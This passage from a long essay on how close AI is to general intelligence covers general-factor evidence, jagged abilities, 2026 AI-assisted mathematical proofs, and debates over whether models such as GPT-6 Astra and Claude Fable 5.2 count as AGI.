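| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 90% |

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, also estimated the share of variation in models' total scores that comes from the general factor. It was 0.94 for models, compared with the mid to high 0.80s for people. They declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence, because the tests were too similar and a real general factor should also cover spatial tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used ten popular tests, likewise interprets the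 result partly as a sign that many of them measure the same thing. The 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) comes from only five tests, all in mathematics, programming or exam-style knowledge.

A single factor seems to support the proximity argument, because whatever improves the models should eventually improve their weak abilities too. It is also compatible with jaggedness. Suppose three models score 0, 1 and 2 human standard deviations above average in mathematics, and −3, −2 and −1 in visual reasoning. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet each model is three standard deviations worse at visual reasoning than at mathematics, which gives all three a jaggedness index of 1.5. Correlation measures whether the models that do better on one test also do better on the other, and it ignores how high each test's scores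 are compared with people's, which jaggedness depends on.

The factor may also mean something different in models. Testing four-year-olds and adults together would produce a very large general factor, mostly because adults are better at nearly everything. IQ tests avoid this by comparing people of the same age. A sample of language models mixes small old ones with large new ones, so much of the factor may reflect how much computing power and data went into each model. That would still be useful to know, since companies keep adding both. But it would not show that a model good at mathematics is likely to be good at a very different task, which is the kind of prediction the general factor lets us make about people.

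### The nearly finished machine that does nothing well

Some people think that no improvement in the scoring could help, because partial progress toward general intelligence doesn't show up in test results. Ben Goertzel and Jared Wigmore made this argument in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), long before the current models. Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, was building an AGI system out of interacting parts. He and Wigmore had noticed that researchers could agree fairly well on tests for a finished AGI but never on a test for a half-finished one. Whatever task someone proposed, such as understanding a story or learning an arbitrary video game, some researchers thought it captured the central problem and others thought a specialised program could do it without solving that problem.

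Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation is that the parts of a general intelligence only work well together. Suppose that such a system performs at a human level with all ten of its components, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven. Suppose also that on any given task, a much simpler specialised program does better than the system with six components. Specialised programs will then beat the partly built AGI on every test, even if the AGI project is the closest to success. The two compared this to a brain, two thirds of which may not be much use either, and concluded that AGI researchers should not worry too much about producing impressive intermediate results.

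They acknowledged that they had proved nothing, and the argument is convenient for people whose system doesn't yet do much, but it has some merit. If a job needs ten abilities and each works independently 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds 11% of the time. That rises to 35% when each ability works 90% of the time and to 90% when each works 99% of the time, so most of the visible gain comes after each ability is already 90% reliable.

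Language models have not behaved like this. GPT-5 scored zero on one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities and less than half marks on four more, yet it was still useful to many people. Its abilities also came from training one system, not from fitting together ten finished parts. Goertzel and Wigmore could answer that GPT-5 is one of their specialised programs, though a very broad one, and that its scores never measured progress toward AGI. That is the different-kind argument again, and it needs evidence about how the models work. The 2011 essay can't provide that evidence, because it predicts high scores for specialised programs and gives no way to recognise a general system that does well before it is finished.

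Richard Loosemore, a reader of the essay, suggested a test that is still attractive. A machine that made coffee in a stranger's house would impress him only if it could also show how it had learned the skills leading up to that. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the final skill and have the machine reveal it bit by bit.

### General intelligence as all or nothing

A different objection is that a system can't be partway to general intelligence, because general intelligence is a single ability that a mind either has or lacks. On this view, it is roughly the ability to form new concepts and build further concepts on them without limit. The evidence that people have it is that we have yet to meet anything in nature, including the minds of other animals, that we cannot model at all. A system that lacks this ability gets no closer to it by gaining more skills.

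This allows someone to say that AI is progressing rapidly but not toward AGI, which sounds contradictory on a scale from 0 to 100. Thane Ruthenis took this position in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), calling the rapid progress "indisputable".

The all-or-nothing view is very hard to test. One might train a model on everything people knew up to some date and see whether it could make the discoveries that came next. If the discoveries are only a year or two away, the model might make them by combining known ideas from distant fields that no single person had read. If they are eighty years away, nearly every person would fail too. So a weak general intelligence and a very good imitation could get the same results.

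Even if the property is all or nothing, progress toward it can be gradual. Water either boils or it doesn't, but a thermometer still shows how far it is from boiling. The ability to build concepts without limit may depend on things that improve gradually, such as memory and reliability, and appear once they are good enough. Measuring that progress requires knowing which quantity corresponds to temperature, and nobody has shown that the average of ten test scores does. But the all-or-nothing view is no reason to doubt that such a quantity exists. The view is also consistent with current models already having the ability but not being very good yet.

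### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the scale for nearly the opposite reason, that general intelligence has too many dimensions. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), they treat it as the ability to use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no natural way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. They imagine someone building a scoring formula anyway, with a penalty for serious weaknesses much like Fourati's. It might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another equally plausible formula would give a very different number.

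They also ask why people should be the standard. Apes presumably have some general intelligence, even though they lack human skills such as spelling. A dolphin that judged us by our ability to echolocate would consider us unintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds that work like ours "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some ways, poor in others, and prone to mistakes that almost no person would make. They doubt that AI will go through a humanlike stage before it surpasses us.

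Some of this arbitrariness matters less than it seems. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities and better on seven, so it comes out ahead under every reasonable weighting. Moderate changes in the weights don't change its score much either. Counting memory storage twice lowers the score from 57 to 52, and leaving it out raises it to 63. The choice of averaging rule matters far more. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that psychologists fixed the list of abilities before anyone had tested these models, so a company cannot pass by choosing the abilities its model has, although the weights were chosen later.

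Human tasks are the right ones to count when asking how close AGI is, because people who ask this usually want to know when machines will be able to do what people do. The objection that this standard is unfair to dolphins works better against the idea that the count measures intelligence itself.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument counts equally against the different-kind argument. If there were a single scale of intelligence, one absurd mistake might show that a system was low on it, but without such a scale, the mistake shows only that the system has a blind spot. They compare images altered to fool a classifier to the optical illusions that fool us, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. A few bizarre errors therefore don't show that a model lacks general intelligence, just as a high IQ score doesn't show that it has it. But a system that failed at a wide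 range of goals in a wide range of environments would have little general intelligence by their own definition, however strange or familiar its failures were.

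## Mathematics: from unreliable sums to proofs of famous conjectures

Mathematics is the clearest case of an erratic AI ability becoming a strong one. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale in 2025. A year later, AI models were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the top of that scale was far below the limit of mathematical ability.

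| Date | What AI systems did |
|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error but got about three in four four-digit sums wrong |
| 2024 | GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems in the AIME competition, and o1 about 74% |
| July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about points exactly one unit apart |
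| September 2026 | OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
| October 2026 | OpenAI released hundreds of new results at once |
| 20 November 2026 | A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| 24 November 2026 | OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 |

GPT-3 had part of a method for adding, but longer sums needed more than careful use of that method. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for the three-digit sums in their test and found fewer than 1% of them, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. It often went wrong by failing to carry a one. It got about 80% of three-digit sums right. If its errors had been occasional slips, with each digit carrying its own small risk of error, that score would mean about 93% accuracy per digit. GPT-3 would then have got 69% of five-digit sums right,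 but it got only 9%.

### What the models did and what people did

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, puts a very tight limit on the error in a known formula for estimating how many primes lie below any number. About three months before the proof, an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, though Anthropic reported that the attempt had produced a smaller result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier.

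On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Lean specialists ran several checking programs on the proof the next day. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, they checked whether the formal statement matches the real hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in Lean. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their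 announcement, which expresses "full confidence" in the proof.

Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began in a simpler setting and steered the work toward one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and that he credits Claude with a crucial idea near the end. The proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. It therefore shows what an expert can do with Claude rather than what Claude can do alone.

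OpenAI's October results are better evidence of independent ability. Williams puts their number at 706, while Torres cites a Quanta Magazine article that reports 377, most of them from a single prompt.

The same collection includes a result on matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Over several decades, researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October, and Shpilka (2026) soon wrote it out for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November, a 111-page paper from OpenAI added the proof that no method can have a lower exponent, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For very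 large tables, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method and 4 if the old conjecture had been right. People had posed the question and built the theory around it, but AI generated the proof.

Hardly anyone expected these results so soon. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Navier-Stokes and Riemann are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. After Navier-Stokes was solved, forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another by the end of the year. Someone who had expected the scattered successes of early 2026 to lead to many more would have predicted this better than the experts. But it is easy in hindsight to pick a field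 where that prediction came true. Tao's March 2026 interview with Patel covered a similar selection bias in reports of AI discoveries, which seldom mention the problems that AI failed to solve.

### A maturing ability or a field with an answer key

One explanation of this history is that the early successes were signs of a general reasoning ability, which then improved, and that the improvement showed first in mathematics.

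The other explanation is that models improved at mathematics because a computer can check the answers, which let companies train them heavily on it. Andrej Karpathy argued in November 2025 that AI training automates tasks whose results people can verify, whereas traditional software automates what they can specify. A task suits this training if the model can start afresh after each attempt, can make many attempts efficiently, and can have each one scored by a program. Models may advance quickly on these tasks and even overtake the best experts. Karpathy expected them to lag on creative and strategic work, and on anything that combines knowledge of the world with context and common sense. This would make models jagged whatever their general ability, because their strengths would appear wherever somebody could build a scoring program.

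The timing supports Karpathy. The jump from GPT-4o's 12% to o1's 74% on AIME came when OpenAI began to train models to reason by reinforcement learning on a large scale. Checks also help after training, by separating sound proofs from convincing nonsense. In 2025, OpenAI still warned that GPT-5 sometimes invented proofs that looked plausible. The cost of catching such errors has since collapsed. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that translating OpenAI's 166-page Navier-Stokes paper into Lean by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. (The comparison is a little unfair, since many copies of a model can work at once.)

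In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, described to Patel what such training leaves out (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He compared two students. The first wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique. The second practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and Patel chose the second. Sutskever said that the models are like the first student, only more so, because companies collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He used this to explain why models that excel in tests can disappoint at ordinary programming, where they may fix one bug by introducing another and then bring back the first.

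By Chollet's definition, the second student is more intelligent, having learned more from each hour of practice. The comparison explains well why we can infer less from a model's high contest score than from a person's. It fits the 2026 proofs less well, since most people who only drill contest problems never prove a famous conjecture. Sutskever could reply that a famous conjecture is still an exact question with a checkable answer, and that a career also involves deciding what to work on.

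### What each explanation predicts

If AI systems got better at mathematics because a general ability matured, they should also improve in fields without automatic checks, after a delay and without special training for each one. A model that has become much better at proofs should also have become somewhat better at judging an essay or planning a wedding. If the gains came mostly from automatic checking, progress in those fields should be slow until somebody finds a way to score them, and they should fall further behind mathematics.

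Mathematics includes both work that is easy to check, such as finding proofs, and work that is not, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. In his June 2026 interview with Patel, Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a good one. No company can train a model on feedback that slow. Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, has written that there is "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. That is what the checking explanation predicts, but it may also be too early to tell, because the proofs are only months old and mathematicians have not yet worked out which of the ideas in them are new.

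Evidence from other fields gives more support to a general ability. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, rose about sixteenfold in a year. The olympiad result also fits poorly with a strict version of the checking explanation. Contestants must write proofs several pages long, which human graders mark, and Alexander Wei of OpenAI said at the time that success had required going beyond training on easily verified answers.

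Defenders of the checking explanation can reply that OpenAI must have found some way to score written proofs. Perhaps it did, but the explanation is hard to test if people can call a field checkable once AI has improved at it. To test it fairly, researchers would have to say which tasks are easy to check before seeing how well AI does on them.

The explanations also conflict less than they seem to. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model never succeeds, so training on checkable problems works only if the model already has some ability. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, such training mostly made models succeed more often on problems they could already sometimes solve. An occasional success is therefore far more useful in mathematics than in wedding planning, because a computer can find a mathematical success and training can build on it.

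### The test case of AI research

AI research includes both tasks that a program can score and tasks that need judgment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own agents completed these tasks unaided. When researchers gave them tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% in March and 46% in October. They did far better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves a finished model (25%).

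The doubling fits either explanation, but the difference between the two types of work is a problem for a simple version of the checking explanation. Code that serves a model is among the easiest work to check, because anyone can test whether its output is right and time how fast it runs. If ease of checking alone determined how well agents do, this should be one of their best tasks, but it is one of their worst.

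Karpathy's other conditions might explain this. Testing such code properly may require a lot of expensive hardware, which would make each attempt slow. The code also has to fit a large private system, so an agent may fail because it lacks context. Or the tasks may just be harder, since Udinmwen calls them complex. OpenAI's percentages aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, and the maturing-ability explanation gives no reason why the agents are three times as successful at one job as at the other.

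The overall figures also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. As agents improve, people may hand them harder tasks, in which case 46% understates the progress since March. But people also learn which tasks suit an agent and stop delegating the rest, which would raise the figure even if the agents were no more capable. OpenAI could rule out both effects by giving old and new agents the same list of tasks.

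If the results are taken at face value, the agents went from about three successes for every ten failures to about eight and a half. If those odds kept growing at the same rate, the agents would complete 90% of two-to-four-hour tasks by early 2028. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and a research project takes more than completing a series of such tasks, because someone also has to decide which tasks to do.

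### Patel and Erdil on what comes next

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for AI progress in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The second milestone would go well beyond AGI.

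The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's position in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), but he doesn't argue that proofs show general intelligence. He calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence", which can solve a Millennium problem but cannot edit his videos. He accepts that models are far stronger in fields where answers can be checked, but argues that AI research is one of them. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters a new video game, or how many open problems it solves. Improvements found this way tend to be general. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed to improve translation but also turned out to work for images.

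In his view, a narrow ability leads to AGI through research. He expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. If so, AGI could be close in time even though current models are not close to it in mechanism or coverage.

Patel thinks Ord's objection supports the opposite conclusion, because AI solved a Millennium problem even without the ability to ask profound questions. He thinks this ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians are disappointed by a proof that doesn't help them understand, whereas an AI company is happy with any method that makes training cheaper, even if nobody knows why it works. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas that already existed. Current models are good at persistently combining known ideas.

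Patel also cites some direct evidence from METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the acceleration.

A reader called Cindy Wu objected that before anyone can improve a score, somebody has to define one that captures what they want and that a model cannot cheat. Wu thinks this is most of the work of making AGI, and that Patel skips it. Patel replied that the best measures already exist. He also described a study he had paid for, which found that better data explains more of the progress in pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs do. The data had improved mainly because machine learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate more, which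 AI could learn to do too. This is a reasonable answer for pre-training, but it helps less with skills such as working out what a user wants, for which nobody has a comparable measure.

The analogy between mathematics and AI research is weakest in how easily ideas can be checked. A model can try thousands of proofs using only the computing power needed to run it, whereas trying a new way to train a large model means training one. Researchers test ideas on small models first, but some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones.

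Ege Erdil's disagreement with forecasts like Patel's is also mainly about computing power. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained his view in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026). Those who expect superintelligence soon believe that AI can keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed amount of hardware and real-world data, by using them more efficiently. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify much confidence, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years. He thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of such rapid self-improvement at over 50%.

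The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 illustrates Erdil's point. Researchers developed better ideas over those six years, but companies also used vastly more computing power, and nobody knows how much of the progress the ideas would have produced without it. If most of it depended on hardware, AI systems that match the best human researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips.

Erdil told Patel that he expects AI systems in 2027 that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control a robot to fold laundry at roughly human speed. His forecasts have also become shorter since 2025, when Patel's interview with him and a colleague began with the claim that AGI would take another three decades. He and Patel could therefore both be right about next year's models and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. A better test of their disagreement would be whether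 AI research keeps speeding up in a year when growth in the supply of chips does not.

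## GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2: models called AGI despite their gaps

Patel calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence and expects AGI to come later from AI research. Other people think AGI is already here, despite the gaps in current models. If they are right, those gaps show how good AGI is so far, not how far away it is.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, their reason was that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas separates a system's generality from its intelligence. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate. He thinks language made the models general, because a model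 has to learn a lot about the world to predict the next word of any text, and people can then ask it for almost anything.

A model can accept any request and still fail at it, though. GPT-2 would continue any text, including a story about counting cookies, but get the count wrong. Agüera y Arcas considers such a model general but not very intelligent. Under the usual definition, a system that attempts the full range of human tasks and fails at most of them is not AGI. The two sides could agree about everything GPT-2 did and still disagree about how to define AGI.

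In April 2025, Ethan Mollick wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, but he thought people could credibly see them as what he called "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable that it often takes human expertise to know where they work. The term somewhat favors the proximity argument, because it implies that these models are already a form of AGI, with unreliability as a flaw. A supporter of the different-kind argument could accept his description of o3 and still object to the name.

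### Breadth and depth without perfection

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, made a fuller case for calling the models AGI in *Nature* in February 2026. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, quotes their definition, under which general intelligence requires sufficient breadth and depth, meaning strong performance in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They judge what is sufficient by clear cases of general intelligence, above all people.

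Johnson, writing for the university, says the four do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike mind, or abilities beyond any person's. The four sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a 2025 test at the same university, judges had already taken GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did real people. The expert tier includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The four think that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that hardly anyone reaches the third.

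Duraisamy's *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, a sympathetic response, identifies the question their argument about gaps starts from: if AGI has to do almost everything "a human" can do, which human? No individual could meet a standard that combined the abilities of the best surgeon, the best lawyer and the best novelist. They conclude that if people have general intelligence despite their mistakes and blind spots, a model can too.

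This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a single gap settles the matter, but it is weaker if the models' gaps are in the ability to learn. A physicist who cannot speak Finnish or repair a boiler could learn to do either, whereas GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories was a gap in the ability to acquire skills. Chen and his co-authors could reply that a person with severe amnesia still has general intelligence. That seems right, but such a person could not do most jobs, so the reply doesn't help if AGI is defined in terms of work.

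### Replies to the Nature essay

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that the essay treats people and models as black boxes and compares their outputs. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so we can only explain it by intelligence. But engineers built the models and know that they work by statistically optimised prediction of the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this explains what the models do without appealing to intelligence, so showing that a system is AGI would require behaviour that its known mechanism cannot fully explain.

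It is hard to see how any computer could meet that condition, since its program and inputs fully explain everything it does. The condition also has the odd consequence that if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, our behaviour would stop being evidence that we are intelligent. And "it predicts the next word" explains very little about particular successes. GPT-2 could not count cookies and other models can, though they all predict the next word, so something else must account for the difference.

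Salvaggio objects that it is circular for engineers to optimise a model to produce language that looks thoughtful and for people then to take that look as evidence of intelligence. This is a serious problem for the Turing test, because its result is the judges' impression. But Salvaggio accepts that code is different, because it either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. The same goes for a proof that passes a computer check. The objection still applies to tasks like consoling a lonely person, where Salvaggio doubts that producing suitable words is enough to do the task.

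In the third reply, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus argue that the essay changes what AGI means. They say the term used to refer to flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high test scores can come from something much narrower. They recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and could then do it with new photographs, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

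They also cite a study in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident verdicts. This finding is more useful than a general claim that models work differently from people, because it predicts where the models will go wrong.

Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount AI's solutions to some of Erdős's problems because the models may have searched through and recombined known techniques, and because some of these problems stayed open mainly through obscurity. The Navier-Stokes problem was well known, although recombination might still explain much of OpenAI's proof. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in ten years. Even if the estimate is right,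 the gain could be small because companies are slow to use the models, not because the models lack general intelligence.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the essay's question more than to its answer. It argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so AI already has it in one sense but not in another. The post adds that the term "AGI" makes people think of science-fiction robots, while "general intelligence" on its own does not.

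### Brockman, Huang and the tests nobody ran

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports. In another interview, he said he personally thought "we're there". A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such declaration that year. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* had reported in the spring that both Huang and the physicist who coined the term believed AGI was here.

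It is unclear how much Brockman meant by it. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. Under an earlier version of that agreement, the arrival of AGI would have triggered contractual changes, but the companies later replaced that trigger with fixed dates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

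AGI Society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. A week after the release, it compared Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. The table combines some entries from that comparison with OpenAI's reported scores and a remark by Marcus.

| Test | What a system has to do | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
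|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game (the Turing test) | Converse like a person | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot account for | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a desktop computer | 72.6% |
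| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions, with tools | 57.2% |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Succeed at eight or more | No AI had succeeded at any, as far as Marcus knew |

Few of these tests have an agreed pass mark for AGI, so most of the scores are neither passes nor failures. Whether 72.6% at operating a computer is good enough depends on what an ordinary office worker would score and on how bad the errors are. Some of the older proposals have a clear pass mark but are impractical. The society's list includes the coffee test, for which a system needs a body, and the Robot Student Test, which can't be run in the week after a release because a robot has to earn a university degree.

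The society also warns against adding together what different models can do. An internal model more capable than Astra found OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, which Astra then formalised and checked. Brockman and Huang spoke within days of the proof, and that timing made the claim about Astra seem more credible.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 on an index that combines many tests, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1. Someone who thinks the AGI era began with Astra therefore has to point to something the index largely doesn't measure, such as Astra's skill at unfamiliar games. Otherwise the era began with an earlier model, quite possibly one from another company.

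*AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), by the advisory company Forrester, calls Astra AGI because it meets a definition that Forrester published 13 months earlier. Publishing the definition first protects Forrester against the charge of adjusting it to fit the result. But Forrester places Astra at only the first of four stages, "competent AGI", and wants its clients to plan for "independent AGI", perhaps in 2027. This replaces the question of how close AGI is with the question of how close the next stage is.

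### A game console, a business plan and a poetry course

Mollick returned to the subject in November, after using Claude Fable 5.2 before its public release. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, which excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. Even by this definition, he judges the model only "almost" AGI. He thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, so he reports what happened when he gave the model some hard tasks.

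Mollick first asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. As far as he could tell, there are no public instructions for reprogramming it. Fable examined the keyboard's two companion apps, learned from their code how to change the lights and detect what the player was doing, and wrote six games, including one where the player cracks a safe by turning the knob. Everything worked on the first try. This is decent evidence of ability on an unfamiliar task, because Fable could hardly have copied the solution, though reading and writing code is what companies train these models to do most.

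To test Fable outside programming, Mollick told it to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning, before the projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had presented the same plan at the end of a semester.

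He stopped Fable before it could start trading, partly because he feared it would take customers' money and give them poor value. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on did not exist yet, and Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%. The trial therefore shows that Fable can plan a business, but not that it can run one. Huxiu describes another AI that did run a shop, in San Francisco. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without scrutiny, and lost $62,000 in four months. It was a different system, but the example shows that running a business takes much more work after the planning is done.

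The third task was to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's 1941 literature course at the University of Michigan, which had 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick wanted a fun version that taught people about poetry without punishing them. Fable built a website covering all 35 major works on Auden's list, annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere, and had other AI agents check the claims against the sources. Mollick found no major errors and thought people would have needed months to do the same.

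But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick complained, Fable produced something for small children, with bells to ring. It also explained why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered without taking into account what Auden had said about it. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but had not identified any of them itself. Mollick wonders whether this was a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. The last explanation is unlikely for the joyless version, because he had asked for something fun and engaging.

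Fable could make the better website, which seems to fit the proximity argument, but it needed somebody else to recognise that its first attempt was a lapse. Brown and colleagues met the same difficulty with mathematics problems, where more attempts produced more right answers but no better way of picking them out. A dozen versions of the Auden course might well include a delightful one, but Fable might still choose the one with the tests. It lacked judgment about its own work on this task, and making it more consistent would not supply that.

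Claude models can notice some of their own limits. Mollick's *The Overhang* (2026) describes how Fable 5.1 reconstructed the writer Umberto Eco's library in 3D from videos, photographs and catalogues. It placed about 5,000 books, marked each as certain, a guess or unknown, and used fog to show the bookcases that no camera had reached. This differs from the overconfidence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues report in judgments of news sources. Knowing that a book's title is illegible is also a different skill from knowing that a website is boring, and a developer can train the first much more easily because somebody can look up the title.

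All of this comes from one user, who chose the tasks and judged the results himself. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not repeat it because he cannot afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes. When Astra came out, Marcus similarly complained that enthusiasts had got an early look and sceptics had not. In his experience, early enthusiasm for a new model often fades.

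### What the doubters want to see

Marcus was pleased that Astra builds explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar games, because he had argued for years that AI would need to do this. But he questioned how robust the skill is. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also pointed out that outsiders don't know how the system works, which makes it harder to predict where it will fail.

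In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight of them would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

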